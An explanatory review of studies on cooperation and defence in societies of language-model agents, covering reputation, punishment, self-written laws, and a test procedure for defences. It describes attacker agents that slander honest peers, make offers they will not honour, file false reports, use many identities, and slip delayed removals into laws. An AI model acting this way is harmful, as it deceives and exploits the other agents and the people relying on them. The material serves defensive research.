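Residents can avoid a defector they have never met if others warn them. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet in which language-model agents rate one another:

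1. After an encounter, each agent describes its partner's reputation in words and scores it from −1 to 1. It also updates a description of its own reputation.
2. The agent decides whether to keep the partner as a contact for future games.
3. If the encounter pleased or displeased the agent, it may tell a third agent. The listener judges how credible the report is, partly from the teller's reputation, then updates its rating and may drop the contact.

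The models make all these judgements without a fixed formula. Ren and colleagues tested 20 agents built on GPT-4o mini, half with selfish personalities and half with altruistic ones. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, or invested money with one another. The table shows the share of cooperative choices at the end, averaged over five runs.

| System | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
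|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents built on two other models, from the Qwen and Gemini families, also cooperated in 95% of cases with the full system and in 10% and 25% without it.

If selfish and altruistic agents made equally many choices, the selfish ones must have cooperated at least 86% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, because altruists who always cooperated would account for only 50 points of the 93% overall cooperation rate. The system therefore seems to have worked mainly by changing how selfish agents behaved rather than by excluding them. They may have cooperated to avoid losing partners. But the system also repeatedly asked them to assess their own trustworthiness and willingness to help, and that reminder alone might have made them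 cooperate. Testing a version that kept the ratings but did not let agents drop contacts would separate these explanations.

Ren and colleagues' agents played a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. According to Heller and Mohlin, cooperation cannot survive under these payoffs among patient, rational strangers who see only one another's past moves. Unlike those strangers, the agents could refuse to meet a defector again, and they could consider why a partner had defected when rating it. They may also have been less selfish than the theory assumes.

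Ren and colleagues included no agents that always defect. Such an agent would not respond to a bad rating, so the others could contain it only by isolating it. In a group of 20 without gossip, it could collect 95 points by exploiting each of the other 19 agents once before they had all learned to avoid it. Warnings could reduce that total, but about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive. Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 points, perhaps because gossip matters little, or perhaps only because few agents needed a warning. Ratings can also fail when reports are false or a defector returns under a new name.

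### Who pays for punishment

If residents cannot avoid a defector, they may still be able to fine it. Suppose all nine residents in the ten-player public goods game keep contributing, and each can pay 1 token to take 3 from the defector.

| Residents that punish | Defector earns | Each punisher earns | Each other resident earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | – | 27 |
| 2 | 31 | 26 | 27 |
| 3 | 28 | 26 | 27 |
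| 4 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| 9 | 10 | 26 | – |

The defector would earn 30 tokens by contributing, so three punishers are enough to make defection unprofitable. Together they pay 3 tokens a round. If one resident instead retaliated by withholding its contributions for three rounds, the bystanders would lose 72 tokens.

When there are defectors to punish, residents that do not punish free ride on those that do and earn 1 token more. If agents copy whoever earns more, punishers can become rarer until fewer than three are left and defection is profitable again. When everyone cooperates, punishers and other contributors earn the same, so the number of punishers can drift down unnoticed because contributions do not change.

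A defector that learns from its losses starts contributing, and the punishers can stop paying to punish it. A fixed defector never contributes, so the punishers have to pay in every round, and the residents never recover the 3 tokens each loses to it. Punishment can still stop others from copying the defector. With three punishers, it earns 28 tokens, still more than anyone else, but with four it earns less than every resident.

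Punishers can discourage other residents from free riding on them by fining those residents too. Suppose three residents fine both the defector and the six residents that do not punish. Each of the three pays 7 tokens and ends up with 20, while each of the six loses 9 and ends up with 18, so punishing now pays better than not punishing. If all nine residents become punishers, each pays only 1 token a round because only the defector is left to fine.

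Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, simulated this idea with eight agents built on Llama 3 70B. In groups of four, the agents split restaurant bills, and an agent defected by ordering the expensive meal. Each agent's instructions gave it one of four strategies:

- A *reluctant cooperator* defects until someone punishes it, then always cooperates.
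- An *easy-going cooperator* cooperates and never punishes.
- A *cooperator-punisher* cooperates and punishes defectors.
- A *moralist* cooperates and punishes both defectors and agents that fail to punish.

After each meal, agents tended to copy the strategies of others that had done better. The table shows which strategies prevailed in each of six runs of ten meals.

| Reluctant cooperators at the start | Model judges the size of fines | Fine is 3 times the punisher's cost | Fine is 6 times the punisher's cost |
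|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | Reluctant cooperators | Moralists and cooperator-punishers | Moralists |
| 3 of 8 | Reluctant cooperators | Moralists | Moralists and cooperator-punishers |

Reluctant cooperators took over when the model itself had to estimate how much payoff each side lost through punishment, so the designer should probably fix the size of the fines. The differences between the last two columns mean little, because each setting was run only once. Moralists and cooperator-punishers also earn the same once defection has stopped, so which of them spreads depends on chance.

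Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that the model followed its assigned strategies perfectly. Their experiment therefore shows what happens if agents punish, but not whether language models would choose to give up some of their own payoff to do so. Reluctant cooperators are also easy to contain, because they cooperate permanently after a single punishment.

### Learning to punish

Reinforcement learners have to discover by trial and error whom to punish, and a rule with no practical purpose can help them. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020) had learners forage for berries, some poisonous. The poison acted with a delay, so agents struggled to connect it with the berries. They did better when eating the poisonous berries was taboo and other agents punished those who ate them.

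When the experimenters added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and obey the taboos, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. This is probably because two taboos gave them more violations to practise on. If so, a population that meets few defectors in training may never learn to punish them well. But eating poison mainly hurts the eater, so the game does not show that learners would punish free riders in a social dilemma when punishing lowers their own reward.

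Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave their agents a built-in motive to punish in line with the group. Each agent sees every punishment in the population and trains a classifier to predict which behaviour the group approves of. The motive reduces the temptation to leave punishment to others, and agents do not need to share their rewards or policies. Shared norms emerged, though whether they benefited the group depended on the conditions.

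An agent that learns norms in this way may also learn a harmful one. Suppose each of nine residents punishes a defection once every ten rounds, while one hostile agent punishes a cooperator in every round. Together the residents average 0.9 punishments a round and the hostile agent produces 1, so agents see cooperation punished more often than defection. A classifier that gave every punishment equal weight could learn to label cooperation as disapproved behaviour. Counting how many different agents punish a behaviour would make this attack harder.

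### Changing the rules during a crisis

A group's rules may stop working. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five language-model agents write their own laws for the GovSim fishery. After each harvest, agents could propose laws as short programs, for example to limit catches, move savings between members or remove a member. Software tested each proposal on a copy of the fishery, the agents voted, and laws that won a majority ran automatically in every later round.

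Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round and starved if it could not cover a shortfall from savings. Rehm ran each of eight models five times, and none of the models were at the current frontier. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Deliberate removals did not count against the group.

| Lake | Sustainable catch (five agents need 35) | Without laws | With laws |
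|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when there were enough fish, but the improvement could be due to chance after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.21). They made almost no difference when the lake shrank.

In the smallest lake, 28 units would feed exactly four agents, so a group could have saved itself by removing one member early enough. Across the three lakes, 17% of proposals would have removed a member named on the ballot, but only 1.6% of these passed. In the smallest lake, 91 of 118 such proposals would have removed at least two members at once, which was more than necessary, and only one of the 91 passed.

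Letting the models reason at length and starting them with 100 units in a common treasury each raised survival in the smallest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. Every group that succeeded with longer reasoning removed members. Once the lake has shrunk, five agents fall 7 units short each round, so the treasury could cover the gap for 14 rounds. Ten of the 40 groups with a treasury kept all five members alive, but most did not share it out in time. Letting one agent pass laws on its own raised survival to 15%, which could be chance.

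Rehm then had agents vote on versions of a single law. They approved it 8% of the time when it would remove a member immediately and the ballot named that member, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later and the ballot named nobody. Overlooking the removal does not fully explain this gap, because when agents saw the full code, they still approved the delayed version more often (35% against 4%), and 80% of those voting on it mentioned the removal in their explanations.

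Rehm planted no defectors, so removing a member reduced the demand for fish but did not stop anyone from cheating. Agents might be more willing to expel a proven defector. When agents read a note saying that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, approval for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. The law they were considering met none of these conditions, and Rehm did not test a law that met them.

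Still, the voting results are a reason to agree on an expulsion rule before anyone has broken it, when it names nobody. A hostile member could exploit voters' greater readiness to approve such rules by proposing a law that removes residents later. In the ordinary games, voters saw only a one-sentence summary of each law and its immediate effects. When Rehm added a line naming the future victim, approval of the delayed removal fell from 55% to 33%. Testing each law against several possible future states, and showing voters whom it would remove, would make a delayed removal harder to hide.

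### Choosing a defence

Partner choice, reputation, punishment and expulsion all require residents to distinguish defectors from honest agents who defect by accident. If honest agents defect by accident 5% of the time, a rule that permanently excludes anyone after a single defection would expel 79% of them within 30 rounds. A rule that requires three defections in a row would expel fewer than 1%, and an agent that always defects would get only three rounds. A group can tolerate this longer trial in a public goods game, where three rounds of defection do limited damage, but in a fishery a heavy harvester could empty the lake in two rounds.

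If residents can recognise defectors and work in pairs, cutting ties with defectors is usually the best choice. It works even if the defectors learn nothing, and residents can go on cooperating with everyone else. There must be enough cooperative partners for the residents, and new links should require the consent of both sides. Reputation helps most in large groups, where residents often meet strangers.

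In a group that shares one resource, a resident can avoid the defector only by giving up the resource. If the group can withhold the resource from the defector or expel it from the group, that protects residents better than punishment does. In the ten-player game, excluding the defector from the pot brings the nine residents back to 30 tokens each, while fining it leaves the punishers with 26. Exclusion is riskier when a project needs a minimum number of contributors, because removing even a poor contributor may make the target unreachable.

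Punishment makes most sense when defectors respond to losses and the group cannot exclude them. If a defector never changes its behavior, punishing it can only stop others from copying it, which may not justify what punishers give up if agents cannot see what others earn.

If residents cannot tell who is defecting, a limit on everyone may still work. In a fishery, if the system blocks any catch above an equal share of the sustainable harvest, even an agent that always defects cannot empty the lake. A fine imposed afterwards is weaker because it does not put the fish back. The limit also stops honest members from taking more in a month when they particularly need it. For a shared pot, the equivalent is a compulsory contribution, which works only if the system can collect it.

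## Testing the defence against an informed attacker

The rule described earlier, which expels an agent after three defections in a row, stops a fixed defector but not an attacker that knows the rule. The informed attacker can avoid expulsion indefinitely by repeatedly defecting twice and then cooperating once. Suppose one attacker joins nine residents who keep contributing in the ten-player public goods game. Over 30 rounds, each resident loses 60 points if the attacker is informed, compared with 9 if it is a fixed defector, which is expelled after three rounds.

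A test with fixed defectors shows only that the defence works against agents that don't try to get around it. An informed attacker can stay just inside a limit or turn the defence against the residents. It can also earn trust before it cheats. *SybilGuard* (Yu, 2008) gives the example of a shared backup service, where deleting somebody's data does much more harm than storing it did good.

### A market under attack

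Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested defences first against fixed defectors and then against attackers designed to beat the best defence. Their simulated market had 18 agents built on DeepSeek-V3, an older language model, and told to care only about their own gain. Each agent could produce one of three goods but benefited only from the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it received of a good it needed. Each agent bartered with seven to nine neighbours and could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and give nothing in return.

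Each run lasted 200 rounds. Four fixed defectors joined in round 51, four more in round 101 and another eight in round 151, bringing the total to 16 defectors among 34 agents. The table shows the average points per honest agent. Agents could send messages in all eight conditions.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Rounds 1–50, no attackers | Rounds 151–200, 16 attackers | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
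| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides agree | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents see reputation scores and can change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Governance | An automatic regulator warns, fines and suspends agents | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | Agents can sign contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
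| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints | Victims can pay to bring a case against a defector | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions | Agents can pay 1 point to take 3 from another agent | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation worked like an escrow service. The agents voted at the start on how the mediator would handle trades. If both sides used the mediator for a trade, neither could take the goods without paying. It charged no fee, and agents used it for 58% of their trades. Honest agents earned 29% more over the whole run than with communication alone. This gain grew from 13% before any attackers arrived to 44% in the last 50 rounds.

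Four of the seven mechanisms left honest agents worse off than communication alone before any attacker joined. Contracts reduced the number of trades from 12,563 to 2,717, partly because agents let many contracts expire or refused to sign them. Ng and Shen suggest that filing fees and the risk of a fine for a false complaint discouraged agents from bringing cases.

### The search for a better attack

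Ng and Shen then replaced the fixed defectors with attackers that used the same language model to decide what to say. They wrote six versions of the attackers' instructions, each based on what had failed before. Honest agents earned 14% more with the first version than with fixed defectors, perhaps because the attackers' offers stimulated trade. The next four versions lowered honest agents' earnings by 2% to 7%.

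The sixth version lowered them by 13.3%, from 1556 to 1350. These attackers tried to make honest agents distrust one another by mentioning real trades and adding suspicions about motives that nobody could check. They also made offers they did not intend to honour. In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents made 28.5% fewer trades with one another than in the run with fixed defectors.

Earnings dipped when each wave of attackers arrived and moved back towards their earlier level within 10 to 20 rounds. Honest agents learned to avoid the newcomers or trade with them only through the mediator. Honest agents' average earnings stayed positive in every round.

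### Does the defence bend without breaking?

Ng and Shen conclude that mediation "can be bent but not broken". Their experiment supports this only for one market, one model and the attacks they tried.

Avoiding collapse was an easy test to pass, since with communication alone, honest agents still earned 89% as much in the last 50 rounds as in the first 50, although almost half the market consisted of fixed defectors. Ng and Shen did not run the communication-only market against the optimised attackers, so the experiment does not show how much of the protection against them came from mediation.

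Each condition also had only one run, so the fall in earnings under the sixth set of attack instructions could be due to chance. The first set raised earnings by a similar amount, 14%. Without a 200-round run free of attackers, it is unclear whether earnings under mediation rose because the mechanism was resilient or because the agents were still learning whom to trade with.

The attackers were less dangerous than they could have been. The simulation forced them to defect in every direct trade, so they could not build up a good record and then exploit it. They were instructed to push for weaker mediation rules, but if the only vote was at the start of the run, as the description implies, they arrived 50 rounds too late to take part. The mediator could not be corrupted, and all goods were of equal quality, whereas in a real market an agent might deliver poor work through an honest mediator.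 In a shared fishery, there is no trade to mediate, because an agent can overfish without a partner.

Earnings were less equal under mediation (Gini coefficient 0.221) than under governance (0.068), so some residents may have earned much less than average.

### False accusations

Reputation and exclusion, unlike mediation, require someone to identify the attackers, and an attacker can exploit this by accusing honest agents. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this with language-model agents that competed in social media marketing, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery. Half the agents in each group were bad. Some had been trained on unrelated examples of harmful advice or insecure code. Others had instructions to win at all costs, sometimes with hints or orders to misuse the reporting system.

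At first, any report removed the accused agent immediately. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the agents trained on harmful examples filed many false reports, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because a rival that overfished harmed them too. But when the bad agents were told to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the fishery's members within three rounds.

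Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports. Their score measures how well a mechanism removes bad agents while sparing good ones, and removing agents at random would score 1. The table summarises the scores over twelve combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

| How the group handles a report | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the accused | 1.36 | 0.74 |
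| Removes the accused if a small language model confirms the report | 2.17 | 0.92 |
| Does the same, but removes the accuser if the model rejects the report | 3.03 | 0.72 |
| Weighs reports by the accuser's record before checking them | 2.58 | 1.25 |
| Does the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 1.77 |

Removing false accusers gave the best average result but also the worst single result. It works well when bad agents file many false reports, but it also removes good agents that make a mistake or whose correct reports the checking model marks as false.

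The last mechanism gives an accuser with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones a reliability of

ρ = (2 + v) / [3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)],

where k sets the size of the penalty. A new agent starts at 2/3. Under the simpler record-based mechanism, which counts each rejected report once, an agent can stay at 2/3 forever by filing two accurate reports for every false one. With growing penalties and k = 3, its reliability falls to 0.12 after 20 accurate reports and 10 false ones.

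Agents may also be able to discount false accusations without a central checker. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), Zhu, Lin and colleagues let agents gossip publicly about one another and added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and slandered honest agents. With most of the eight language models tested, honest agents still earned more than the attackers. That comparison does not show how much the slander reduced honest agents' earnings, since they could have earned less than before and still beaten the attackers.

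### When most accusations are wrong

Even without false reports, an accurate detector can accuse mostly honest agents if attackers are rare. Suppose 2 of 100 agents are hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile agents but wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average it flags

0.95 × 2 = 1.9 hostile agents and 0.05 × 98 = 4.9 honest ones.

Only about 28% of the accusations are right (1.9 of every 6.8). If half the agents were hostile, as in Ye and Steinhardt's groups, 95% of the same detector's accusations would be right. A detector that looks reliable in a test with many attackers can therefore be unreliable in normal use, where attackers are rarer.

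Automatic exclusion would remove about five honest agents to catch two hostile ones. If the group ran the detector ten times and its errors were independent, it would expel about 40% of its honest members. For 90% of flagged agents to be hostile, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of honest agents.

An alarm should therefore usually lead to a mild, reversible response, such as a limit on the size of trades, compulsory mediation or a second check. If the second check had the same error rates as the first, 88% of the remaining accusations would be right, and the two checks together would still catch 90% of the hostile agents. These figures hold only if the two checks make mistakes independently. If both use the same trading records, they will probably both flag an honest agent with unusual habits. Where waiting is dangerous, as in a shared fishery, the group can suspend a suspect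 at once and restore its access if the second check clears it.

### One attacker, many names

Ratings, votes and gossip count identities, and one attacker may control many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this attack and showed how hard it is to prevent without a central authority that certifies identities. An illustration in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows one agent using three identities to report good dealings with a fourth identity that it also controls.

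Suppose nine honest agents share a system that works as long as fewer than a third of its members are hostile. An attacker with one identity makes up a tenth of the members. With five identities, it makes up 5 of 14, or 36%, and the protection fails.

A group could ask each newcomer to prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a computer an hour. Douceur identified two problems. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. And unless the group tests all identities at the same moment, the attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzles in turn for any number of identities.

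Asking existing members to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem either. If three members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker that gets three identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as it likes.

A group without a central authority can still make false identities expensive. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 66 million payments by software agents to online services, most of them around a cent. They report that when a market ranks services by use, an attacker can fake a typical ranking for about a quarter of a cent by paying itself.

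The proposed alternative rates a service separately for each buyer, based on where else the customers of the buyer's current services spend money. A fake customer counts only to the extent that it has spent money at a service the buyer already uses, and the attacker does not get that money back. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the version that best predicted buyers' choices cost the attacker about 20% of the buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9% for a standard rule that counts shared customers.

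If a buyer has spent $10, that is still only about $2. The protection also assumes that the attacker runs no service the buyer already pays. An attacker that first provides an honest service, as in Yu's example, would break this assumption.

### A fresh name after each offence

An agent with a bad record may also discard it by rejoining under a new name. Under Ye and Steinhardt's last mechanism, an accuser whose reliability had fallen to 0.12 could return to 2/3 this way. Their groups had fixed membership, so no agent could do this in their study.

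Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what happens when new names are free. In their model, players are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, T = 2, S = −1 and P = 0. Everyone can see the history attached to each name. Each round, new players replace a share α of the population.

If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, and nobody gains by defecting. But if players can change their names at will, one can defect on a cooperator, gain 1 point, and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. The group can prevent this only by putting newcomers at a disadvantage.

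Friedman and Resnick call their solution "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect on them. In a large population where mistakes are rare, the smallest probability of defection that removes the incentive to change names is

q = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)].

If a tenth of the players are new in each round, established players must exploit newcomers in about 58% of their encounters with them. A newcomer's average payoff in its first round is then −0.05 instead of 1. Honest newcomers get this lower payoff too, because nobody can distinguish them from offenders who have changed their names.

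The population's average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 in this example. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population where a few players are malicious or make mistakes. If there were no malice or mistakes, the group could trust newcomers and threaten that everyone would defect after a single offence, but even one malicious player would trigger that threat and destroy cooperation.

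The dues are just large enough to deter a player who wants to earn more, but they do not deter an attacker that ignores its own score. Distrust still limits what that attacker can take under each new name. A test should therefore include both honest newcomers and returning attackers, and report how much the defence lowers each group's score.

An entry fee can replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich attacker may keep out poor honest members. Friedman and Resnick prefer a trusted intermediary that gives each person one permanent name per community. Encryption can prevent the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. For software agents, the name would have to belong to the person or company running them, since an operator can copy an agent as often as it wants. This would also stop one operator from using many names at once, but it would require the kind of central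 authority that Douceur found necessary.

### The test procedure

A full test compares the group with and without the defence at each of the first three steps and repeats each condition with independent populations.

1. **Run the group without attackers.** The difference in residents' returns is the cost of the defence. The experimenter should also count how many honest members the defence punishes or excludes, and how honest newcomers fare. In Ng and Shen's market, this step alone would have raised doubts about four of the seven mechanisms.

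2. **Add fixed defectors.** Their number should include the small share expected in real use, because a detector's accusations are much more reliable when attackers are common. If the defence fails here, there is little point in looking for a cleverer attack.

3. **Optimise an attacker against the defence.** The attacker should know the rules and revise its strategy after each attempt. It needs the options that a real attacker would have, such as behaving well at first, filing false reports, using several names and returning after expulsion. The search should start from several different strategies, since improving a single one may miss a better attack.

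4. **Repeat the strongest attack on new populations.** Choosing the worst of several single runs exaggerates the harm. If six attacks had no effect at all and results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8%, the worst of the six would still appear to reduce earnings by about 10% on average.

5. **Remove the attacker and measure recovery.** The experimenter should leave ratings, broken links and expulsions in place, because they may go on harming honest members after the attacker has gone. Ng and Shen's attackers stayed until the end, so the rebound in their market shows adaptation to an attack but not recovery from one.

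6. **Report the worst case beside the average.** This includes the most damaging attack, the worst run and the resident that lost most, along with how many attacks the experimenter tried. The strongest attack found shows how much harm is possible, but a longer search might find a worse one.

A defence's average performance across attacks is useful if the operator knows how often each kind of attack will occur. An informed attacker will look for the one that works best, so a defence with a slightly lower average and a much better worst case is usually the safer choice. In Ye and Steinhardt's comparison, that favours escalating penalties for false reports over removing every accuser whose report fails the check.
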